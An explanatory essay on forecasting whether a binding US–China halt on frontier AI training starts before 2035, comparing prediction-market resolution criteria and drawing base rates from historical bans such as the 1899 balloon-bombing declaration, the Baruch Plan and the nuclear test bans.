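# Forecasting a global AI pause before 2035: what past technology bans imply

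## What a global AI pause is and how to define one for a forecast

A global AI pause is a proposed halt to the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, binding on the governments whose companies build them. Researchers and campaigners have called for some form of pause since 2023, but no binding international halt has come into force. A forecast of whether one will start before 1 January 2035 needs a much more exact definition of a pause than a campaign does.

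Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. The central step in that work is the training run, the computation that produces an AI model. Engineers measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the largest runs occupy whole data centres. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. The main proposals for a pause would not restrict inference, so existing chatbots would keep working.

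Few organisations can afford to train frontier AI models. The United States and China are far ahead of other countries, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The best-resourced developers named in Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* are all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have less money but are close behind. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, The Next Web (2026) reported. In March 2026 the top American model led by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

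The most serious reason for wanting a halt is the fear that AI could kill everyone. Many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances cause human extinction, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop AI development before AI far surpasses human ability. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford also quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the risk above 10% within the next decade. Many people want a slowdown for more ordinary reasons. The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China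 verifiably slow AI?*, lists lost jobs, inequality, cyberattacks and data centres' electricity use, and cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

Advocates want pauses of different lengths. An open letter in March 2023 called for at least six months. In October 2026, a group of academics proposed a pause of about ten years, enforced by making only chips that can run models but cannot practically train them. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes both. MIRI's agreement could last decades.

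### Base rates, and why the wording comes first

There has never been a global AI pause, so forecasters usually start with past cases they consider comparable, called the reference class. The base rate is how often the event happened in those cases. For an AI pause, the obvious candidates are earlier attempts to ban or suspend a technology, such as a type of weapon or a line of biological research. If governments had seriously attempted 20 such bans and 4 had taken hold, the base rate would be 20%. A forecaster would then adjust that figure for whatever makes AI different.

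The base rate depends on what "taken hold" means, and careful historical research can't make up for a vague definition. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10 of the 20 attempts ended in a signed agreement, that 6 of those agreements came into force, and that 4 of the 6 bound the countries furthest ahead in the technology. The base rate is 50% if "taken hold" means that an agreement was signed, 30% if it means that the agreement came into force, and 20% if it means that the agreement also bound the leading countries.

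The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years scoring expert predictions, found that many experts made forecasts too vague to mark right or wrong. According to Harford, Tetlock addressed this by tying each forecast to an objective measure and setting a deadline. Forecasting sites do this with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened.

### Five events that people call a pause

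At least five events are called an AI pause, or are similar enough to one that people quote their probabilities interchangeably.

| Event | What has to happen | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company pause | One leading company stops some training or research | Every other company may carry on |
| National halt | The United States or China orders a halt on its own territory | The rival state may carry on |
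| AI treaty | Both states join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Training may continue at full speed |
| Global AI pause | An enforced halt or cap binds both states for at least six months | Training may resume afterwards |
| Indefinite ban | An enforced halt binds both states and has no planned end | The parties may still repeal it |

Some forecasting questions about AI pauses count even a brief pause by one company. Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events, has an *AIPAUSE* contract that pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses the training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Read literally, this would include a pause of a single afternoon. OpenAI's two-week partial halt, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covered in August, seems to qualify easily. Manifold's *Will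 OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, copied from the forecasting site Metaculus, was a little stricter because it required a stop to all runs above a certain size, but its rules added that "the length of the pause does not matter". Prices on questions like these can be high without any government action. In October 2026, traders on another exchange, Polymarket, gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training within the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

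A pact among companies would go further but still leave governments out. One item in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* (2025) requires frontier companies to agree not to advance capabilities for at least a month. Merely going a month without releases does not count, which is sensible because companies sometimes do that anyway.

Opponents of a pause usually attack a national halt, which almost no campaigner wants. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue about this confusion, in which the supporter keeps proposing a mutual agreement with China and the opponent keeps replying that America cannot stop alone. The piece quotes the activist group PauseAI, which asks for an international treaty that China also signs, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the goal is not for one's own country to stop research and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent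 protests for a pause, describes a sequence without a national halt, in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, then the world. So events need not move through the table one step at a time.

An AI treaty need not stop AI development. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". Two governments that promised to tell each other about their large data centres would arguably satisfy it while training ever larger models. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026, but such an agreement could forbid particular uses or dangerous behaviours without limiting the size of training runs.

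Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to measures that fall short even of a treaty. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain innovation on either side. The November understanding that humans should take part in military decisions concerns one use of AI, not its development (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

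Some of these events contain others. An indefinite ban that has bound both states for six months is also a global AI pause. A global AI pause includes a national halt in each country. A national halt stops at least one leading company, provided the companies obey. Probabilities can therefore only fall, or at best stay level, as the event gets more demanding:

P(indefinite ban) ≤ P(global AI pause) ≤ P(national halt) ≤ P(company pause)

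This gives a forecaster little more than upper and lower bounds on probabilities. Knowing that a company pause is nearly certain, for example, does not usefully limit the chance of a global one.

The AI treaty stands outside the chain. Two governments could sign a treaty without halting anything, and they could also halt training through matching national laws without signing a treaty. To get from one probability to the other, a forecaster has to add up both routes:

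P(pause) = P(treaty) × P(pause, given a treaty) + P(no treaty) × P(pause, given no treaty)

In another example with invented inputs, the chance of a treaty is 30%, and the chance of an enforced halt is 20% if there is a treaty and 2% if there isn't. The chance of a pause is then 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 7.4%. Quoting the 30% as the chance of a pause would overstate it about fourfold.

Much smaller changes in wording also matter. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* depends on whether the two states have signed such a treaty, while its sister question depends on whether they are party to it. A state normally becomes a party only when it ratifies, which may happen years after signature or never. In 2025, Metaculus users gave signature by 2035 roughly twice the probability of membership. The exact ratio means little, because only 19 people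 had forecast on signature and the two readings were months apart, but signature should be the more likely of the two.

Governments can turn a pause into an indefinite ban long after it starts, so a forecaster who waited to learn whether a halt was permanent could wait for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions this precedent in its notes.

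### The Manifold criteria

Manifold is a website where users write questions and bet play money on the answers, and a question's price serves as a probability. One question, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, has a deadline of the end of 2033 and unusually detailed rules. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary or open to review, though the question also accepts indefinite halts. The question resolves YES only if four conditions all hold.

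The first condition requires a treaty, a policy or a coordinated set of national policies, not just advice. The measure must either explicitly aim to stop the training of frontier systems beyond a defined capability threshold or impose strict limits on computing power or capabilities that are clearly meant to prevent AGI.

The halt must cover the most powerful general systems, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone would not count. Under the rules, a system can qualify because of the size of its training run, because policymakers describe it as AGI or as a catastrophic risk, or because it is a material advance on the best current models.

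The condition on actors can be met in two ways. Under Option A, all major technological powers adopt the moratorium, including at least the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Under Option B, termed a "coercive coalition" in the rules, only some of the major powers adopt it, but they commit to enforcing it on everyone else. They must use diplomatic pressure, such as sanctions or export controls, and make credible statements about escalation, which may include cyber or military measures against AGI projects that refuse to comply. Its stated purpose is to capture the attitude "we will stop this globally, even if others resist".

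Finally, the pause must have real enforcement, such as monitoring of computing power, licensing, chip controls, inspections, penalties or plans to shut down forbidden training runs. If the intention to enforce is unclear, the answer defaults to NO unless there is explicit evidence of plans to use coercion.

These rules are good by the standards of forecasting questions. They exclude summit declarations, voluntary pledges and narrow bans. But they leave several points open, any of which could decide the outcome.

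The largest gap is that the rules set no minimum duration, so a moratorium that collapsed after three weeks would count as fully as one that lasted until 2050. It is also unclear whether the agreement has to take effect. It must be "formal" and "publicly announced", and the powers must have "adopted" it, but a government may announce a treaty at a summit, sign it a year later and ratify it after that. Some bettors may expect the question to resolve YES on the day of the summit and others only after ratification, so the same market price would cover bets on different events.

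Other Manifold questions use incompatible standards on this point. *AI Singularity Props* requires only signatures from at least the United States and China. One answer in *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* requires a moratorium that has been implemented and "appears to be working", which is a much harder standard to meet.

A very high cap on training runs might well satisfy every condition without requiring any developer to change its plans for years. For example, governments could set the cap at a hundred times the size of any run yet attempted, declare that it exists to prevent AGI, and send inspectors. The rules are also unclear about whether a halt on deployment alone would count. Their opening lines allow for a halt on either training or deploying frontier systems, but the detailed condition on substance refers to training, or to limits on computing power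 and capabilities. If companies could still train any system but not release it, two reasonable judges might disagree about whether that was a pause.

Option B, the coercive coalition, does not require China to agree to anything or to stop. The United States and the European Union could halt their own companies and threaten Chinese data centres, and the question would resolve YES even if Chinese training went on as before. Read literally, the text does not require the United States to take part either, since it offers American leadership only as an example. Option A is stricter than many people would want. Even a pact without loopholes between the United States and China would fail it if the United Kingdom and the European Union did not join. Such a pact could count only under Option B, and only if it included threats against outsiders.

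Careless bettors lose money on such details. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that prediction markets "are constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The missing year matters less. If the yearly chance stays constant, a 10% probability by 1 January 2034 becomes about 11% by 1 January 2035.

### A working definition

From here on, the term has one meaning:

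*A global AI pause is a binding halt or cap on frontier AI development, in force in at least the United States and China for six months or more, with monitoring or penalties, starting before 1 January 2035.*

The window is 8.07 years long, counted from 6 December 2026. A pause must start within the window, but its required six months can run past the end. A pause that began in December 2034 would count if it lasted until June 2035.

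**Who is bound.** *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by Poleg, shows that the two states account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch's database. A halt that bound only one of them would leave a leading developer free to continue. Requiring Britain and the European Union to join would restrict little additional training, and the forecast would then count a successful halt by the two states alone as a failure. Binding companies instead of states would be too weak. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a pact among them would leave many chips uncovered. Most of those chips do other work, but their owners could use some of them for training.

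The pause must last at least six months, the minimum that the 2023 letter asked for. That is long enough to exclude a freeze of a few weeks that might follow an accident, and short enough to include a moratorium that governments plan to review. The threshold is arbitrary. A one-year minimum would work about as well and would lower the probability somewhat, but a ten-year minimum would define a different kind of event.

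A pause counts only once it is in force, not when it is signed, since an American president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves. The purpose of a pause is to stop training runs, so a treaty isn't necessary either. If each government binds its own companies by law or executive order, the halt counts, even if the governments' measures are linked only by an understanding between their leaders.

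A pause can be either a halt to training or a cap on its scale, but a cap counts only if it prevents training runs that leading developers would otherwise start. Inference may continue, as it would under most serious proposals. MIRI's proposed agreement, for example, keeps current AI applications available while restricting dangerous research and the scale of training.

A halt counts as enforced if it is backed by either monitoring or penalties. The United States might rely on fines and China on administrative supervision, so requiring foreign inspectors in both countries would exclude halts that did stop the work. Under this lenient definition, a halt that one side secretly broke would still count as long as the law stood and somebody was trying to enforce it. A stricter definition could require that the halt work, but then the forecast could not be resolved until historians had access to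 the archives. If a government openly let its companies ignore the rule, the halt would no longer be in force and the six-month count would stop.

The definition here counts a pause regardless of its motive. Kalshi's contract covers only pauses for safety reasons, but a halt that voters demanded to protect their jobs would stop the same training runs. Governments also rarely act for just one reason.

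### Three borderline cases

Suppose that in 2029, after a serious accident, the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom sign a treaty that caps training runs and provides for inspectors. The treaty takes effect only when all four have ratified it, and all do except the United States, where the Senate never votes. Metaculus's question about signature would resolve YES and its question about membership NO. Manifold's question could plausibly resolve YES on the day of the signing. Under the working definition, there would be no global AI pause, because no binding cap would be in force. That would change if the president ordered American companies to respect the cap in the meantime, China did the same with its companies, and both orders carried penalties and stayed in force for six months.

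In the second case there is no treaty. In March 2031 the American president and the Chinese State Council issue separate orders on the same day. Each order forbids any training run larger than the largest so far, requires data centres to report their activity and sets heavy fines. The orders do not mention other countries, and both governments lift them seven months later. This is a short global AI pause, but both Metaculus treaty questions would resolve NO. Manifold's most likely would too, since Britain and the European Union have adopted no restrictions and neither the United States nor China has threatened other countries. The working event and Manifold's each include cases that the other leaves out, so neither event's probability is an upper limit on the other's.

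The hardest case is a coercive coalition. In January 2033 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan halt frontier training by law, cut off chip exports to every country that refuses to join, and threaten to disable foreign data centres by cyberattack. China refuses and keeps training. Manifold's question resolves YES through Option B, but the working definition gives NO because China, one of the two leading states, is still building stronger systems. Some forecasters will find that too strict, and they would have a point if the coalition's threats were certain to succeed. But a threat only shows what governments intend, and China might hold out for years. If China later ordered its companies to stop, with monitoring or penalties, the six months would begin when the order took effect.

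## Choosing which past bans to count

To calculate a base rate, a forecaster has to decide what kind of case belongs in the reference class, find every such case, including failed attempts, and judge each outcome by the same rule. Finding the cases is the hardest part. Treaties that came into force are easy to find, but a proposal that failed in committee may be recorded only in a diplomat's papers.

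A forecaster who counts all attempts to restrict any weapon has dozens of cases, but most of them look little like a halt on AI. Counting only bans on developing a valuable technology that bound the leading states gives a much closer comparison, but there may be two such cases or none. No rule determines how narrow the class should be, so the best a forecaster can do is try several classes and compare the resulting estimates, which vary a lot for technology bans.

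### Three existing collections

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has the largest collection, with about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held it back or abandoned it after developing it. Some were decisions by one country, some were coordinated, and some were imposed by outsiders. Maas subjectively rates each case on how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons transfer to AGI, and warns that many cases need much more analysis.

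Maas's essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), shows how varied the cases are. Japan's shoguns suppressed firearms for 250 years. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The list is a good source of case studies, but we can't calculate a base rate from it. Maas included each case because somebody seemed to have held back, so the success rate is 100% by construction.

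*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a smaller list kept by the research group AI Impacts, has the same limitation. The group has investigated three of its 17 entries: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Another 11 are plausible but not yet investigated. The last three, which include the "AI winters" when funding for AI research dried up, are cases where people passed up a technology for other reasons.

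AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts cases in which somebody had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. The researchers looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and then chose promising ones. For each case they investigated, they recorded the main actors, the period, the reason for restraint and the value forgone. For geoengineering, they estimated that value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

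Only the third collection, Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), includes failures. It tabulates 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the New START nuclear treaty, with the year, agreement, legal status, type of restriction, motive and outcome of each. Scharre and Lamberth call an attempt successful if it restrained how states developed, produced, deployed or used a weapon. By their labels, 24 attempts were successful or largely so, 5 had mixed results, and 12 failed, collapsed or were short-lived. The outcomes of the other three, all ancient, are unknown.

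Of the 41 attempts with known outcomes, 24 (59%) succeeded. That rate is much too high to apply to AI, mainly because of which cases the table includes.

### Missing failures and easy successes

Nearly every row in Scharre and Lamberth's table describes a restriction that was adopted. Only one row, on a proposed submarine ban, describes a treaty that never took effect. The table omits the 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, although Scharre and Lamberth note elsewhere in the paper that states never adopted them. Nobody knows how many other failed proposals are missing. If there were 20 (an invented number), counting them would lower the success rate from 59% to 39%.

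Three other rows are cases of tacit restraint, where rivals held back without an explicit agreement: saw-backed bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. Scharre and Lamberth count all three as successes. They could hardly have found a failure of this kind, because when rivals fail to reach an unspoken understanding, the result is an ordinary arms race, which historians don't record as failed arms control.

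Maas, by contrast, thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because they remember dangerous new weapons and the collapse of arms control but rarely hear about weapons that nobody built. *Technologies in Decline*, an academic volume, describes a similar "innovation bias", in which researchers study how technologies rise and neglect how they fall.

Historians probably overlook both technologies that people quietly abandoned and proposed bans that governments quietly ignored. The second omission matters more for this forecast. A global AI pause has to be binding in at least two countries, so it would almost certainly begin with a public proposal. The relevant record is therefore what happened to such proposals, and abandoned technologies such as Teller's unbuilt bomb add little to it.

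Many of the recorded successes were also easy. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. States have kept their promise not to put weapons on the moon, for example, but they had little military reason to put them there.

The three cases AI Impacts investigated have a similar problem. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa writes that it is hard to tell who was really tempted. For example, releasing covid vaccines sooner would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The temptation is clearer with AI because companies plainly expect to profit from it, and Korzekwa gives the example of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

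### Whether some cases were restraint at all

One of Maas's examples is the electric car, which was about as popular as the petrol car in the United States in the 1900s and then declined. Maas attributes the decline to culture, saying that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found this deeply implausible and thought it more likely that batteries could not compete with the combustion engine until recently.

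Another reader defended Maas by arguing that nobody can separate the cultural causes from the technical ones. The reader said electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand-cranking. If buyers had cared more about pollution, investment might have followed and improved the cars. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the energy density of batteries had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, and that compared with a change that large, the hand-cranking explanation had too many steps and too weak an effect.

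Gietelink Oldenziel has the stronger argument here, although the growth in battery performance since 1990 doesn't prove that heavier investment would have failed in 1910. Maas already concedes in the essay that the reasons for restraint are often hard to establish, and that in some cases people apparently gave up on a technology because they thought it unworkable or too expensive.

A forecaster of an AI pause doesn't need to settle the matter. The electric car declined without anyone seriously attempting to ban it, so it doesn't belong in a reference class of attempted bans, and neither do the sawmills. Many of Maas's other cases can be excluded because they involve only one or two countries. Few people doubt that a single government could slow its own AI industry, but many doubt that the leading states would all do it together.

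### All technologies or all serious attempts

Most of the arms control attempts in Scharre and Lamberth's table succeeded, but the table covers only cases where somebody tried to restrain a military technology. Across all military competition, they write, arms control is "the exception rather than the rule", because states usually compete in military technology without any limits.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that there have been 1,000 important technologies, 40 serious attempts to ban one of them, and 10 lasting bans. Dividing the lasting bans by all technologies gives a base rate of 1%, the chance that a technology picked at random ends up under a ban, while dividing them by serious attempts gives 25%, the chance that a serious attempt works.

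The next two sections count serious attempts, meaning proposals for a ban or moratorium that reached formal talks between governments or that the field's leading researchers adopted. Campaigners have been asking for a halt to AI since 2023, so the count leaves out most inventions, which nobody has ever proposed halting.

This choice has two drawbacks. Governments seldom open formal talks on a ban they have no interest in, so this group of cases is skewed towards success. Efforts to halt AI development also have not clearly reached the threshold for a serious attempt. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 is not a negotiation over a halt, and the leading developers did not stop training in response to the 2023 letter. Anyone who starts from the success rate of serious attempts therefore also has to estimate the chance that a serious attempt to halt AI development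 happens before 2035.

Even with a single dataset, the choice of cases changes the answer dramatically:

| Cases counted from Scharre and Lamberth's table | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts with a known outcome | 24 of 41 | 59% |
| The same attempts, with mixed results counted as successes | 29 of 41 | 71% |
| Tacit restraint left out | 21 of 38 | 55% |
| 20 forgotten failures added (invented number) | 24 of 61 | 39% |
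| Only bans that cover developing a weapon | 5 of 5 | 100% |

The five bans in the last row restrict development, as an AI pause would, but only two of them closely resemble a pause, so the row is less encouraging than it looks. The five cover nuclear-free zones, biological weapons, chemical weapons, land mines and cluster munitions. The nuclear-free zones bind countries that have no nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China have not signed the land mine treaty, and the United States has not signed the one on cluster munitions. That leaves the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme when it signed the biological weapons ban.

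### The coding scheme

For each serious attempt, the record needs the same six items.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| First serious proposal | The year when the proposal first reached formal talks or leading researchers adopted it |
| In force | The year when the ban or moratorium took effect, or "never" |
| Leading developers bound | Yes, partly or no, when the measure took effect |
| Verification | Inspections, some other agreed form of monitoring, or none |
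| Valuable and fast-moving | Two separate judgments, both as of the year of the proposal |
| Held for ten years | Yes if the measure still bound the leading developers ten years after it took effect and none had openly abandoned it |

A failed proposal stays in the record, with "never" in the second row, because the main fault of the existing collections is that they leave such proposals out.

Each attempt at a ban counts once, even if it produced several treaties, and a renewal counts as part of the original attempt. Scharre and Lamberth are less consistent. They give the Outer Space Treaty two rows in their table, one for weapons of mass destruction in space and one for weapons on the moon, but they put five nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow in a single row.

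The item on leading developers is there because a long list of signatories can be misleading. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that it would be hard to call a ban successful if most of the world ratified it but the states that produce or use the weapon did not. Their table has no column showing whether those states ratified.

Judging a technology's value as of the year a ban was proposed guards against hindsight. The diplomats who first tried to restrict bombing from the air did not know what bombers would do to cities in the Second World War.

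Secret violations go in a note and do not change the result of the ten-year test, because the working definition of a global AI pause also counts a halt that one side secretly broke. A pause has to last only six months, so a measure that fails the ten-year test can still be a precedent for one. The record should therefore also show how long each measure lasted.

### A worked example: bombs from balloons

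In 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. The case is simple enough to code in full, but several of the items still require judgment.

Russia proposed the ban on projectiles from balloons in a note of 30 December 1898 that set out a programme for a peace conference at The Hague, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. The delegates accepted it the following July. The ban also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", took effect on 4 September 1900 and expired on 4 September 1905. The year in force is therefore 1900, and a strict coder would date the first serious proposal to 1899, when formal talks began.

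Most of the great powers were bound. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* lists ratifications by France, Germany, Russia, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Japan. Britain does not appear, and the United States signed but has no ratification date. Britain's absence matters much less here than it would in a treaty about warships, because Britain was not a leader in the air. Ted Richard writes in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) that even in 1907 the British and American military air programmes were negligible, while France led the field and Germany had a significant fleet of airships. The entry for leading developers is therefore "yes", though it would be "partly" if the term meant all the great powers.

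The declaration had no mechanism for inspection or enforcement, as Worthington (2003) points out in *The Unfriendly Skies*. It hardly needed one, because it restricted only the use of balloons in war, and bombing is easy to detect. Governments could still build as many airships as they liked. An AI pause would have to restrict the building of AI systems, which is much easier to hide.

In 1899 balloon and airship technology was advancing quickly but had little military value. Worthington writes that powered airships could fly at 23 kilometres per hour by 1893 and that inventors were starting to fit them with internal combustion engines. But nobody could aim a bomb from a balloon. Captain Crozier, an American delegate, reported that the people hit might have nothing to do with the fighting, so injuring them would bring the attacker "no practical advantage". He proposed limiting the ban to five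 years because he expected the technology to improve. Historians disagree about what the Americans wanted. Richard cites one who says that Crozier tried hard to make the ban permanent and another who says that the American delegation was perhaps the most active in opposing a permanent ban.

The ban held for less than ten years. By the time governments met again at The Hague in 1907, steerable airships had arrived and aeroplanes were developing quickly. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. Thirty powers supported the proposal, five including France and Russia voted against it, and nine abstained, according to *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper report of the time (Papers Past). Germany agreed only on condition that everyone else did. The renewal went ahead without France, Germany, Russia, Italy or Japan, and Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. On 1 November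 1911, an Italian pilot fighting the Ottoman Empire in Libya carried out the first bombing from an aeroplane (Smithsonian Magazine, *The World's First Warplane*). When a member of Parliament asked whether the belligerents were observing the ban, the British foreign secretary answered that Italy had never signed it (Hansard, 1911).

Coding this case from treaty status alone would give a badly wrong result. The 1907 renewal was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so the ban has formally remained in force for more than a century.

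Scharre and Lamberth fairly call the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons "short lived", but by the standard of a six-month pause it was a success, because it bound the leading air powers for five years. It also applied during the war of 1904 and 1905 between Russia and Japan, which were both parties. But balloons were so inaccurate that neither side gave up much by not bombing from them. Frontier AI is already valuable, so the closer comparison is probably the 1907 conference, where the leading air powers refused to give up a weapon that was starting to work.

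## The record of weapons bans

### The Baruch Plan

Governments first discussed giving up the atomic bomb after it had destroyed two cities. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, is the closest precedent for stopping a decisive technology early, because only the United States had the bomb, and it still had fewer than 20 in 1947.

The physicist Niels Bohr warned Franklin Roosevelt of a nuclear arms race in the summer of 1944, a year before the first atomic test. In December 1945 Stalin agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy, and by March 1946 a group of American advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, had a detailed plan. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the advisers did not trust inspections alone, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that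 could serve a weapons programme. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no state would be at a great disadvantage if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose as American delegate, presented a harsher version to the commission on 14 June 1946. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto, and a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. States would destroy all their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

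Neither side moved in the six months that followed, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as the *New York Herald Tribune* reported in an article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

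Much of the argument at the time was about the veto, which probably mattered least. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war. His better objection was to the order of the stages. He argued that the Soviet Union had nothing to bargain with except American ignorance of its research and its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go on.

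Inspection was an even harder problem. Washington needed enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme, and Moscow, which had one, regarded that much access as a threat to its survival. Stalin had ordered a crash effort in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. Soviet archives complicate this a little. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal in November 1946 for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but the paper warns against concluding that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

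American support was weak too. Many officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries together had more than 10,000 warheads.

Zaidi and Dafoe say the failure had more than enough causes, and they doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. They also warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case. The case is still easy to classify as a failed ban, because leading governments seriously proposed halting a valuable, fast-moving technology in 1946 and the halt never took effect.

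### The test bans

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll with almost twice the predicted force. Its fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon* (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). In May 1955 Soviet diplomats proposed an end to nuclear testing as part of a disarmament plan that also required the closure of all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* calls that requirement a clear nonstarter for Washington.

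A nuclear test ban became practical only in 1958, when scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to study whether violations could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The next day, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed through final tests that autumn and then stopped.

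This moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, nearly six times the minimum length for a global AI pause under the working definition. It would still not meet that definition, because each government had only announced that it would stop testing and could resume whenever it liked. France did not take part and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

Meanwhile the three powers negotiated over a permanent ban but could not agree on inspections. They came close to a deal in the spring of 1960, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the chance passed. Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from the Soviet military, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later. Public opinion was no obstacle, since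 Americans had favoured testing by two to one in a Gallup poll that July, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In 1962 the nuclear powers set off a record 178 explosions.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into trying again, but they still could not agree on inspections. American negotiators had once wanted 20 a year, and Kennedy was now willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three, and by the following July he would not accept even one. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

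The treaty left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them from a distance. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on a text in ten days. The American, British and Soviet governments signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October. Washington had suggested much the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the missile crisis made old terms acceptable, though only after more than eight months.

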